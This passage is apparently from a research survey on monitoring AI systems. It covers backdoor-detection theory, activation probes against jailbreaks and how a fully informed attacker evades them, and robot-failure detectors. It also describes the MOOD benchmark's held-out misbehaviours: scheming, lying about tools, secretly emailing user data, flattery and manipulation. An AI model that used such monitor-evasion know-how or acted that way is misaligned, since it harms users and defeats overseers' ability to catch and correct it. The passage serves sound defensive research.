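With unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's best probability of winning is

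$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The winning strategy trains a fresh function on random examples of the suspect function's answers, uses it to predict the answer for the suspect input, and repeats this many times. If most predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender rejects the input. This works because the examples rarely include an altered answer, so the fresh functions don't learn the backdoor. For $d=1{,}000$ and a backdoor that alters one answer in a million, the proof gives an error of about 1.5%. At one in 10,000, it guarantees nothing better than guessing.

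That strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient strategy exists for general circuits of moderate size, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker can scramble the circuit so that even a defender with its full description does hardly better than random guessing. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit.

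A monitor can efficiently defend some simpler functions by reading their internals. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If inputs are uniformly random, a share $2^{-k}$ of them reaches any given leaf at depth $k$. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $a$ in the original tree and one at depth $b$ in the altered tree. The trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is a share of at least $2^{-(a+b)}$, so $a+b$ must be large if $\varepsilon$ is very small. Since the trigger is random, $a$ is almost always small, so $b$ must be large. The monitor therefore only needs to flag inputs that reach an unusually deep leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of normal inputs reach depth 20.

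Flagging unusual internal values doesn't always work, though. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample, found by Thomas Read, in which the original function is $f=x_n\wedge x_{n-1}$ and the altered one computes

$$a_1=x_1,\qquad a_k=\big(a_{k-1}\vee (x_n\wedge x_k)\big)\wedge x_k,\qquad f^*=a_{n-1}.$$

The two functions differ only on the trigger, the input where $x_n=0$ and all the other bits are 1. On random inputs, every "and" and "or" operation in $f^*$ receives each possible pair of values with probability at least 1/8. A monitor that checks each operation separately therefore finds only common values on the trigger.

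A monitor that compares distant steps would do better here. If $x_n=0$, then $a_k$ equals 1 only when the first $k$ bits are all 1. For $n=20$, $x_{20}=0$ and $a_{19}=1$ occur together in about one random input in a million. This is a reason to fit one detector to several layers jointly instead of giving each layer its own alarm, although an attacker could presumably spread the signal over more than two steps.

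The researchers were motivated by concern about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops cooperating when they are absent. They point out that the analogy is imperfect because the trigger in the game is random, while in a trained network the bad behavior and its trigger both result from training. Training fresh copies might therefore reproduce the problem instead of exposing it, which makes monitoring the network's internals more attractive. The defender of a trained network can also inspect the training data and process, an advantage the game leaves out.

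### Jailbreaks visible in the middle layers

There is some evidence that a language model's activations can be used to detect a jailbreak even when the model complies. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, trained a small probe on each layer of several Llama and Qwen models, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. Adding text to disguise harmful requests reduced refusals by 41%, but reduced the performance of probes on middle layers by only 6%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes flagged 91.1% of prompts in a separate jailbreak collection.

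The maze agent that tracked the cheese but sometimes ran to the corner is a similar case, because activations can contain information that doesn't control the behavior. Liu and colleagues suggest that late layers override the earlier signal. Their probes show that the signal is present, but they don't show that the model ever uses it.

Different disguises hid the request from probes at different depths, and no layer was reliable against all of them. The researchers therefore trained a combined detector on five to eight layers of each model, choosing layers that separated harmful from harmless prompts well and didn't duplicate one another.

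They tested these detectors against three kinds of attacker:

- **Fixed collections of prompts.** Nobody had written these to evade the probes. Three of the collections came from research on image generators. The combined detectors caught between 76% and 99% of the harmful prompts in those three at their default threshold.
- **Fixed disguises** added to harmful requests, as described above.
- **An attacker with full knowledge** of the layers, probes and thresholds. This attacker always evaded a probe on a single layer, and evaded the combined detector in up to 58% of cases.

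In another test, the fully informed attacker also had to keep the activations close to those of a request the model refuses, and consistently failed. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that such attacks are infeasible. But a real attacker has no reason to accept the extra restriction, so the 58% is more relevant. Monitoring several layers is clearly harder to evade than monitoring one, but it is still far from secure.

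The results on fixed collections are also weaker than they look. The harmful training examples were 1,000 prompts derived from sexually explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 sentences about pleasant scenes at home. A probe can separate the two sets without learning anything general about harm, and may flag anything that doesn't resemble a home scene.

One test collection, a mixture of tweets and other text, suggests that this happened. The combined detectors were about 84% accurate on it, but about 84% of its texts are harmful, so flagging everything would do as well. The published precision and recall imply that the detectors flagged more than 90% of the harmless texts. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, recall was only 5% to 26%. The 91.1% on jailbreaks could partly have the same cause, since it is the share of jailbreaks flagged and doesn't account for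 false alarms on similar but harmless prompts.

A test on longer conversations is more encouraging. Without further training, the combined detector told harmful conversations from harmless ones with 97.0% accuracy, which it couldn't have done by flagging everything. But the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in style may have helped.

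## Robot policies that fail under changed conditions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that controls a robot. It takes camera images, the robot's current position and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first few, and the VLA then plans again from new images. Developers usually start with a network that already handles images and text, then train it on recorded demonstrations of many tasks. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) gives typical success rates of 80–90% on tasks from training and 30–60% on new ones.

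### Task failure as a stand-in

Studies of robot monitors score alarms against task failure because it is hard to observe whether a robot is pursuing the intended goal. Task failure is easy to check, for example by seeing whether a bowl ended up on a plate. It is closer than unfamiliar input to what a monitor should catch, but it is still an imperfect measure of unintended behavior.

Scoring robots only by task success mixes failures of capability with wrong goals. A robot that drops the bowl pursues the right goal badly, while one that smoothly places the wrong object on the plate resembles the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. Both count as failures, but a robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the plate counts as a success.

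A label for the whole episode also doesn't show when things went wrong. In an example from *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, a robot grasps a carrot correctly and fails only when it tries to place the carrot in a bowl, so most of the failed episode is normal.

### A detector fitted without failures

Seligmann and colleagues designed VLA-FAIL to work without failed episodes, which are expensive to collect and can be dangerous. It computes a Mahalanobis distance on the last activations before the output and scores whether successive plans agree. It raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

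Many VLAs, including the two in the study, X-VLA and π0.5, produce a plan by starting from random numbers and correcting them in several steps. Their activations, and therefore the distance, depend on the random start as well as on the scene. To remove the effect of the random start, Seligmann and colleagues reuse one set of random numbers for every input and record the activations at the first correction step. The network always receives pure noise at that step, so the fixed set is not unusual for any scene. At later steps the half-finished plan depends on the scene, so a fixed plan might be unusual even for a familiar scene.

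The last layer has one token for each planned movement. VLA-FAIL fits a separate mean and covariance matrix for each position in the plan and keeps the highest of the distances. Movements further in the future are harder to predict, which may be why their activations have a different distribution. Detection was worse on most tasks when all positions shared one mean and covariance matrix.

The plan check uses the overlap between plans. If a VLA plans ten movements and the robot carries out five, the other five cover the same moments as the start of the next plan. Let $a^{\text{old}}_{i,d}$ and $a^{\text{new}}_{i,d}$ be the gripper positions that the two plans give for the $i$-th of $n$ shared moments, along direction $d$ in space. The disagreement is

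$$c=\frac{1}{3n}\sum_{d=1}^{3}\frac{1}{r_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a^{\text{old}}_{i,d}-a^{\text{new}}_{i,d}\right| ,$$

where $r_d$ is how far the new plan moves the gripper along that direction during the shared moments (with a small minimum, so that a nearly still robot doesn't get a huge score). Suppose that along one direction the old plan has the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm and the new one has it at 13, 15 and 17 cm. The gap of 3 cm is large for a movement of 4 cm, and that direction contributes 0.75 before averaging over the three directions. In a sweep of 40 cm, the same gap would contribute only 0.075. Since a robot sometimes has good reason to change its plan, the score is a running average in which the newest disagreement counts for 10%.

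Seligmann and colleagues tested both scores on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts per task and model, and on Libero-Plus, a simulated benchmark that alters familiar tasks. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all levels of recall. A random score would have an area about equal to the share of attempts that failed, so the numbers can be compared within a column group but not between tasks.

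| Task | X-VLA: distance | X-VLA: plans | X-VLA: both | π0.5: distance | π0.5: plans | π0.5: both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
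| Mixer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Libero-Plus, Object | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Libero-Plus, average | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The distance did well on X-VLA but was unreliable on π0.5. On Kitchen, the 95% interval for π0.5 ran from 0.41 to 0.82 over three draws of the fixed noise, so the result seems to depend on the draw. Every method struggled on Cups with π0.5, so the low score there is little evidence of a weakness specific to the distance.

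Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination of the plan check and the distance is robust across tasks, but their figures support this weakly. Averaged over the six real tasks, the plan check alone did about as well as the combination on X-VLA (both about 0.94) and better on π0.5 (0.83 compared with 0.77). The distance is more useful for its speed, since it often detected failures earlier when it and the plan check were about equally accurate. It also tended to do better when the robot repeated an action endlessly or fell back on movements that didn't fit the scene.

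Once a threshold was set, the distance caught only 7% of failures on Blocks with X-VLA and 3% with π0.5. A conformal rule set the threshold from 20 successful attempts, with a permitted false positive rate of 5%. With those settings, a new score must exceed all 20 calibration scores to raise an alarm, so one success with an unusually high score can make the monitor nearly useless. The same procedure worked on Drawer with X-VLA, where the distance caught 96% of failures and 89% of its alarms corresponded to actual failures.

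VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which both the activations and the plans look consistent. Seligmann and colleagues mention robots that confidently stop or ignore their instructions, and these failures are the most like goal misgeneralization. The method in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) could catch some of them because it pairs a plan check with a separate vision-language model that monitors whether the task is progressing.

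### Learning from failed attempts

Gu and colleagues object that a detector fitted only on successes treats every unfamiliar situation as a failure, which is a problem because people want to use VLAs on new tasks. They plotted one VLA's activations in two dimensions and found that failed attempts at different tasks gathered in the same region. This suggested that a probe might learn signs of failure common to many tasks, and their detector, SAFE, is a probe.

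The simpler of SAFE's two versions passes the last hidden layer's activation $z_\tau$ at each step $\tau$ through a small network $g$, squeezes the result to between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma$, and adds up the results:

$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma(g(z_\tau)).$$

Training raises the scores of failed attempts and lowers those of successful ones. Gu and colleagues left 3 of 10 tasks out of this training in the simulator LIBERO, and 1 of 4 per robot in the simulator SimplerEnv. The table compares the AUROC of this version with that of a Mahalanobis score.

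| VLA and simulator | SAFE, trained tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Mahalanobis, trained tasks | Mahalanobis, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.620 | 0.589 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.936 | 0.838 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.771 | 0.743 |
| π0 (reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.884 | 0.528 |
| Average | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.675 |

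On average, the probe transferred to new tasks much better than the Mahalanobis score. But the whole advantage comes from two of the four rows, and the Mahalanobis score did slightly better in the other two. Both methods also used the same failures, because Gu and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score as the distance to successful attempts minus the distance to failed ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well an anomaly detector that doesn't use failures, like VLA-FAIL's, would do on new tasks.

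*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports a less favorable result for the Mahalanobis distance on OpenVLA, with a balanced accuracy of 0.670 on trained tasks and 0.513 on new ones (guessing gives 0.5). The paper also criticizes SAFE for labeling every step of a failed attempt as a failure, even those where the robot was still doing well. Its own probe is instead trained so that the highest score in a failed attempt exceeds the highest score in a successful one. A second term in the training objective rewards a clear rise in the score partway through each failed attempt. The probe improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points over the best earlier probe and didn't need labels for when the failures began.

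On a real robot, SAFE raised its alarm after the arm had frozen in one example and after an object had slipped from the gripper in another. Such alarms can still prevent further damage, but they don't warn of the failure in advance.

### A black rectangle in front of OpenVLA

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for a signal in the steps before a failure. They ran a version of OpenVLA trained on LIBERO tasks on five of those tasks, with 20 attempts per task in each condition. In one condition, they covered part of every camera image with a black rectangle. The robot's surroundings, the instruction and the rule for success stayed the same, so this is a covariate shift. The success rate fell from 57% to 17%.

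For each failed attempt, Mahato and Ren logged the time of the first wrong-object grasp, drop or stall, or the end of the attempt if none of these occurred. They trained a linear probe to recognize the last steps before that time from a single activation per step. As a simpler alternative, they took the direction from the average activation in successful attempts to the average in failed ones. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the last 15 steps before a failure from other steps of failed attempts with the rectangle. They tested three of the 32 layers in the language-model part of OpenVLA.

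| Score | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 0.952 | 0.801 | 0.972 |
| Difference of averages | 0.666 | 0.585 | 0.654 |

They also measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied when they shifted the image slightly, but this score reached only 0.496, no better than guessing. The weak result for the difference of averages is less surprising, because a direction that distinguishes failed attempts from successful ones needn't change as a failure approaches.

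The probe's high scores don't show that it can predict failures. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested it on separate runs, but both runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The seed, the attempt and the step determine how the rectangle is applied, so that was the same too. Suppose the robot drops a pot at step 200 of one attempt in the first run. In the second run, that attempt starts from the same position with the same view, so the robot will probably drop the pot at about the same time. A probe that has memorized how the scene looks around step 200 can then recognize the steps before the drop without having learned anything about failures in general.

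Mahato and Ren therefore call the result retrospective separability. It shows that a linear probe can separate late steps from earlier ones in attempts much like those it was trained on. Splitting the data by attempt wouldn't fix this, since every test attempt would still have a near-copy in the training data. A test of prediction would need new starting positions and seeds.

When the camera image jittered instead, the same layer-16 probe reached an AUROC of 0.689 without retraining, so its signal isn't entirely specific to black rectangles. But the starting positions were again the same, and the probe could be responding to poor image quality in general or to how far the task has progressed. The drop from 0.972 is also hard to interpret, because jitter changes both how the images look and how each attempt unfolds.

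Under a third change, a shift in color, OpenVLA failed none of 100 attempts, so there were no failures to detect. This is odd because it failed 43 of 100 attempts on unaltered images. The runs may have differed in something besides color.

To test the probe as an alarm, Mahato and Ren set its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on unaltered images. The layer-16 probe then produced an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt on those images. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since many attempts on unaltered images fail anyway. But frequent warnings are also expected when a threshold is calibrated on single steps instead of whole attempts.

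### Alarms from features with names

A SAFE alarm is a single number that doesn't show what went wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called MIND whose inputs are named features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of three VLAs to obtain dictionaries of features. A feature received a name such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closes next" if the named condition held at least 90% of the time when the feature was active. The name also had to pass this test on attempts that weren't used to choose it.

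The monitor records which named features are active, how often each was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on and off. A linear classifier trained on successful and failed attempts turns this record into a score. Without the history, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.13 on two of OpenVLA's three sets of tasks.

For π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues moved the objects up to 13 cm and rotated them up to 45 degrees, until about 30% of attempts failed. This shift resembles the moved coin in CoinRun, though the monitor's training data included failures of the same kind. The table compares MIND with a similar monitor that uses the full activation, with the share of successful attempts that had a false alarm in brackets.

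| VLA and tasks | Full activation | Named features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, simulation with moved objects | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

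The difference between 0.991 and 0.988 is well within the margin of error, so the named features do as well as the full activation but not better. On π0.5 in simulation, MIND also caught 99% of failures rather than 95%. Its alarms again came after the failure began, by a median of 10 steps rather than 25.

The results on the real robot are much weaker, and the confidence intervals of all four scores include 0.5. There were only 19 attempts at the stove task and 22 at the cups task. The operator also stopped the robot about two seconds after something went wrong, so few frames showed a failure. Each task had eight successful attempts, so a false alarm rate of 13% means one false alarm.

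Named features let a person see why the alarm went off. In one illustration, the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, which suggests the robot is closing its gripper too early. But the automatic explanations gave the right kind of failure in only 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA attempts. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to missing concepts, since the features don't cover every stage of a task.

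To test whether OpenVLA uses the features, they also held one at a time at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 features named after a direction of movement, the share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, a feature named after one direction made the arm move the opposite way. A feature's name can therefore be accurate about when the feature is active but wrong about its effect.

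There is little evidence on which layer of a VLA to monitor. Ahmed and colleagues chose layers near the middle because the scene is well represented there, while SAFE and VLA-FAIL use the last activations before the output. No study has compared many layers while keeping the rest of the monitor the same. Mahato and Ren tested three layers, and their results show no steady trend.

### Watching only the actions

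Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, argue against using activations at all. A VLA's activations mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behavior, so a small probe trained on a few tasks may learn what failure looks like in those scenes and then do poorly on a new task with other objects. Activations are also unavailable to anyone who uses a VLA through a company's servers.

At each step, the ActProbe detector computes the mean squared disagreement between overlapping plans, much like the plan check in VLA-FAIL, and the size of the planned movements, since oversized corrections often precede a failure. A small network with memory uses the sequence of these values, the time elapsed, and a numerical summary of the task description to estimate the probability of failure. The network is trained on both successful and failed attempts.

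Huang and colleagues scored only the first quarter of each attempt, to test how well the methods warn of failure early. This also makes the test fairer, because failed attempts often run until the time limit, and a score that adds up over time could partly measure the length of the attempt. The table gives the AUROC for ActProbe and for the version of SAFE described above.

| VLA and simulator | SAFE, trained tasks | ActProbe, trained tasks | SAFE, new tasks | ActProbe, new tasks |
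| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0.589 | 0.714 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.809 | 0.763 | 0.679 | 0.738 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.742 | 0.774 | 0.615 | 0.763 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.737 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.738 |

The two perform about equally on trained tasks, but ActProbe is ahead by an average of 9 percentage points on new tasks. This fits the objection that probes on activations learn the scene, and is consistent with the VLA-FAIL results, where the plan check alone was hard to beat.

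But part of ActProbe's advantage comes from the task description. In a GR00T test on five task categories, ActProbe beat SAFE in all five with the description but in only three without it, and in one of those three by just 0.2 percentage points. The comparison also covers only simple probes on the last hidden layer. Activations from other layers, or a probe trained on many more tasks, might transfer better.

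Neither ActProbe nor SAFE worked well on a real robot. Huang and colleagues trained both detectors in simulation and tested them on a different robot, which made 12 attempts to pick up a pear and 12 to pick up a milk carton. ActProbe was right about 6 of the pear attempts and 5 of the milk carton attempts, and SAFE was right about 2 and 3. The better of two trivial rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, is right about at least 6 of any 12 attempts, so neither detector beat it.

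Monitoring only actions also has a limitation that more data wouldn't remove. If a robot picks up the wrong object with smooth, consistent movements, its actions give little sign of the failure, just as the CoinRun agent's action probabilities gave little sign that it was running past the coin. Activations could in principle reveal which object the robot is reaching for, but the AUROCs in these studies don't show whether they do, because the scores combine wrong-object failures with drops, stalls and missed grasps.

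## Language models in unfamiliar situations

Researchers can separate kinds of failure more easily in language models than in robots, because anyone who reads a conversation can label what the assistant did wrong. Feng and colleagues used such labels to build MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that tests whether detecting unfamiliar conversations helps catch misbehavior. The earlier examples of the Swahili conversations and the lie about a failed software call come from MOOD.

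### Seven kinds of misbehavior left out of training

Existing guard models were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. MOOD therefore restricts the training data. Developers may start from any pretrained language model but may train the monitor only on about 534,000 general instruction-following examples and about 85,000 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues created the labeled conversations by taking prompts from an existing public collection, having a language model write answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and having a second model rate the harm.

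The test conversations contain seven kinds of misbehavior that the training data leaves out. In four of them, the prompt is already unusual:

- The user gets around the assistant's restrictions with a jailbreak, such as a harmful request written in code.
- The assistant pretends to have used a tool that doesn't exist or that returned an error.
- The assistant secretly uses a tool, for example emailing the user's data to someone when asked whether 17 is prime.
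- The assistant writes a program with a security hole.

In the other three, the prompt is ordinary and only the answer is unusual:

- The assistant's visible reasoning describes a hidden harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection ("scheming").
- The assistant flatters the user extravagantly instead of answering truthfully.
- The assistant subtly pushes the user toward harmful actions in order to gain control over them.

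To check the separation between the training and test data, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for each kind of misbehavior in samples of both. It found the right kind in at least 93% of every test set. In the training data, it found six of the kinds in at most 4% of conversations each and the controlling answers in 7.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these training-data matches to the language model's mistakes.

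### Adding a distance to a safety classifier

To the guard model's estimate of how unsafe a conversation is, Feng and colleagues add a measure of how unfamiliar it is, the Mahalanobis distance from safe training conversations:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

They chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, without using the held-out failures. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. A conversation with a guard score of −2 and a distance of 55 gets −2 + 0.1 × 55 = 3.5 and passes. If the distance is 90 instead, it gets 7 and raises an alarm. A large enough distance raises an alarm whatever the guard score is.

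A second detector used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict safe conversations, so high perplexity indicates unusual wording. The table gives recall in percent for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% on familiar safe conversations.

| Misbehavior | Guard model | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
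| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling answers | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Average of the eight rows | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

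The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which are the easiest to catch. For the seven held-out kinds alone, average recall is 31.3% for the guard model, 38.1% with the distance and 39.2% with both detectors. Jailbreaks and scheming account for about 60% of the gain from the distance. Every version misses more than 90% of the tool deception and insecure code cases.

Perplexity does poorly at detecting shifts that produce only a few surprising words, such as one irrelevant tool call, because it averages over the whole conversation and those words have little effect on the average. A flattering answer contains many surprising words, so it affects the average more.

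For the distance, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, built on Qwen2.5 32B, along their main directions of variation. Familiar conversations lay close to a line from safe to unsafe. Tool deception and insecure code, the two kinds with the largest reported improvement, lay far from it. But improvement was measured relative to the guard model's recall, so a rise from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code counted as infinite, although recall on jailbreaks rose more in absolute terms, from 32.0% to 54.2%. Perhaps ordinary variation in thousands of other directions hides most of the difference from familiar conversations, as in the earlier example with 512 dimensions.

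The distance raised average recall on all six models tested, by between 2.6 and 7.6 percentage points. A monitor that used both detectors and was built on a model with 1.5 billion weights did slightly better (36.7%) than a guard model with 32 billion weights used alone (36.0%). The gain also depends on the threshold. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2 9B, the distance added 1.2 points at a false positive rate of 0.5% and 12.2 points at 2%.

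Labeled examples of other failures helped more. When Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on six of the seven held-out kinds and tested it on the seventh, recall averaged 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for the original guard model with the distance. Part of this gain comes from similarity between the test sets, two of which involve tools. The trained model still missed almost all insecure code, with a recall of 1.9%.

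### Which activations the detector reads

The MOOD detector reads only the final hidden layer, at the last token of the conversation. Feng and colleagues did not test intermediate layers, so the benchmark provides no evidence about which depth is best.

Recall depends heavily on which activation is used. Using the guard model's activation at the last token gave an average recall of 44.8%. Averaging over tokens, taking the maximum over tokens, or using the pretrained model before its safety training gave between 39.3% and 40.6%, hardly better than the guard model alone. Feng and colleagues suggest that safety training concentrates information about harm at the last token, because the guard model makes its judgment there. They compared these options on the held-out failures themselves, so the 44.8% may be slightly optimistic.

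The guard model is also separate from the network whose behavior is in question. It reads a finished conversation that another model or a researcher wrote, so its activations can show that the text is unusual but not how the assistant arrived at its answer.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

At the threshold used in the table, the guard model alone flagged none of the 500 harmless Swahili conversations. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding the distance raised it to 98.4%.

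These false alarms, which the stated FPR leaves out, change how one should read the headline gain. Suppose that 1% of harmless traffic is as unfamiliar as the Swahili conversations. The monitor with the distance then flags

$$0.99\times 1\%+0.01\times 98.4\%\approx 2.0\%$$

of all harmless conversations. A guard model alone could use a looser threshold and flag about as many. At an FPR of 2%, its average recall is 44.1%, almost the same as the 44.8% that the distance achieved. So if harmless traffic contains even 1% of such surprises, the advantage nearly disappears.

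Feng and colleagues reply that false alarms of this kind are easy to remove. When they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to define normal, the share flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on misbehavior stayed at 44.8%.

It may seem odd that 20 examples can matter among tens of thousands, but the arithmetic of the Mahalanobis distance allows it. Suppose that there are 40,000 normal conversations and that Swahili moves the activation by 100 standard deviations in one direction. That adds 10,000 to the squared distance. With 20 Swahili conversations in the fit, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about

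$$1+\frac{20}{40{,}000}\times 100^2=6,$$

and the contribution falls to about 1,700.

The remedy works if the new conversations all deviate in roughly the same direction. It also makes the detector less sensitive to everything else that deviates in that direction, which might include harmful conversations in Swahili. MOOD contains none, so the effect on them is unknown. Someone also has to notice each new kind of conversation and confirm that it is harmless before adding it. A developer can do this in advance for a new language, but the first false alarms are unavoidable in a situation that nobody foresaw.

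### Normal answers for unusual reasons

The MOOD scores measure how unusual a conversation is. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposed looking instead for answers that a network produces by an unusual internal process. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a network to report what it knows.)

In an example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), cameras watch a diamond in a vault and a network predicts what they will show over the next hour. The network may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The picture is the same either way, so nobody can tell from the output which reason applies. Christiano's strategy is to find out why the network predicts the diamond in cases without tampering, and then check whether the same explanation holds for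 a new case.

Nobody has a general method for extracting such explanations, so experiments use substitutes. The simplest is to treat unusual activations as a sign of an unusual process. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead uses influence functions, which estimate how much two examples depend on the same weights. If an answer depends on different weights than the trusted examples do, the network probably produced it in a different way.

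### Models with a faulty rule for some names

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran the most detailed test of the idea on language models. It trained "quirky" models to answer correctly when a question mentions Alice, and to apply a faulty rule, which sometimes still gives the right answer, when it mentions Bob. The researchers fitted the detector only on questions that mention Alice, then tested whether it flagged those that mention Bob.

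Detection was easy with just these two names (average AUROC 0.95), but a detector could reach that score by checking whether the word "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the faulty rule. The trusted data paired easy questions with four names from the first group. The test paired hard questions with the other 12 names from the first group and 12 from the second. A detector that flags every new name or every hard question can't separate normal from faulty answers in this test, because both come with new names and hard questions.

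With more names, detection on Mistral 7B improved on only one task and became much worse on many. Much of the original success probably came from the names themselves.

The results for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, split sharply by task. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance.

| Task | Average over single layers | Layer 10 | All layers combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.925 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
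| Subtraction | 0.907 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.936 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Squaring | 0.930 | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| Population of a city | 0.504 | 0.621 | 0.491 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.532 | 0.503 | 0.541 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.513 | 0.616 | 0.517 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.525 | 0.531 | 0.532 |
| Science questions | 0.419 | 0.517 | 0.365 |

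Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the tasks in the last three rows, so there was no unusual process to find and these are not really failures of detection. Llama did learn the faulty rule for population and sentiment, and the detector missed it in both tasks.

Another problem with the population and science tasks was that nearly all the easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so even the normal test questions were very unlike the trusted data. This imbalance can't fully explain the result for Llama on population, because it did not prevent detection on Mistral.

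### What differs between layers

On Mistral, combining layers sometimes worked much better than using a single layer. EleutherAI reports that single layers had an average AUROC of 0.635 on population questions, while all layers combined reached 1.000. On the hemisphere task, combining layers raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.988. The single-layer averages include layers that are nearly useless, so a well-chosen single layer would come closer to the combined result. But the best layer varies between models. Johnston and colleagues used layer 10 for the Mahalanobis distance on Llama and layer 25 on Mistral, although both models have 32 layers.

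EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations on population questions suggest why the choice of layer matters. At layer 1, the activations formed clusters that matched neither the names nor the answers. By layer 16, the direction of greatest variance separated normal questions from those with the faulty rule. The second direction separated easy questions from hard ones, perhaps because it tracked the size of the city. At layer 28, the clusters were further apart. A Mahalanobis distance depends on both directions, so a hard but normal question can also look anomalous.

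On sentiment questions, the activations at layer 16 separated true answers from false ones but did not separate normal questions from faulty ones. Layer 28 separated normal questions from faulty ones only slightly. The model had learned to switch rules, but the switch was barely visible along the main directions in the activations.

### Changing the score or the features

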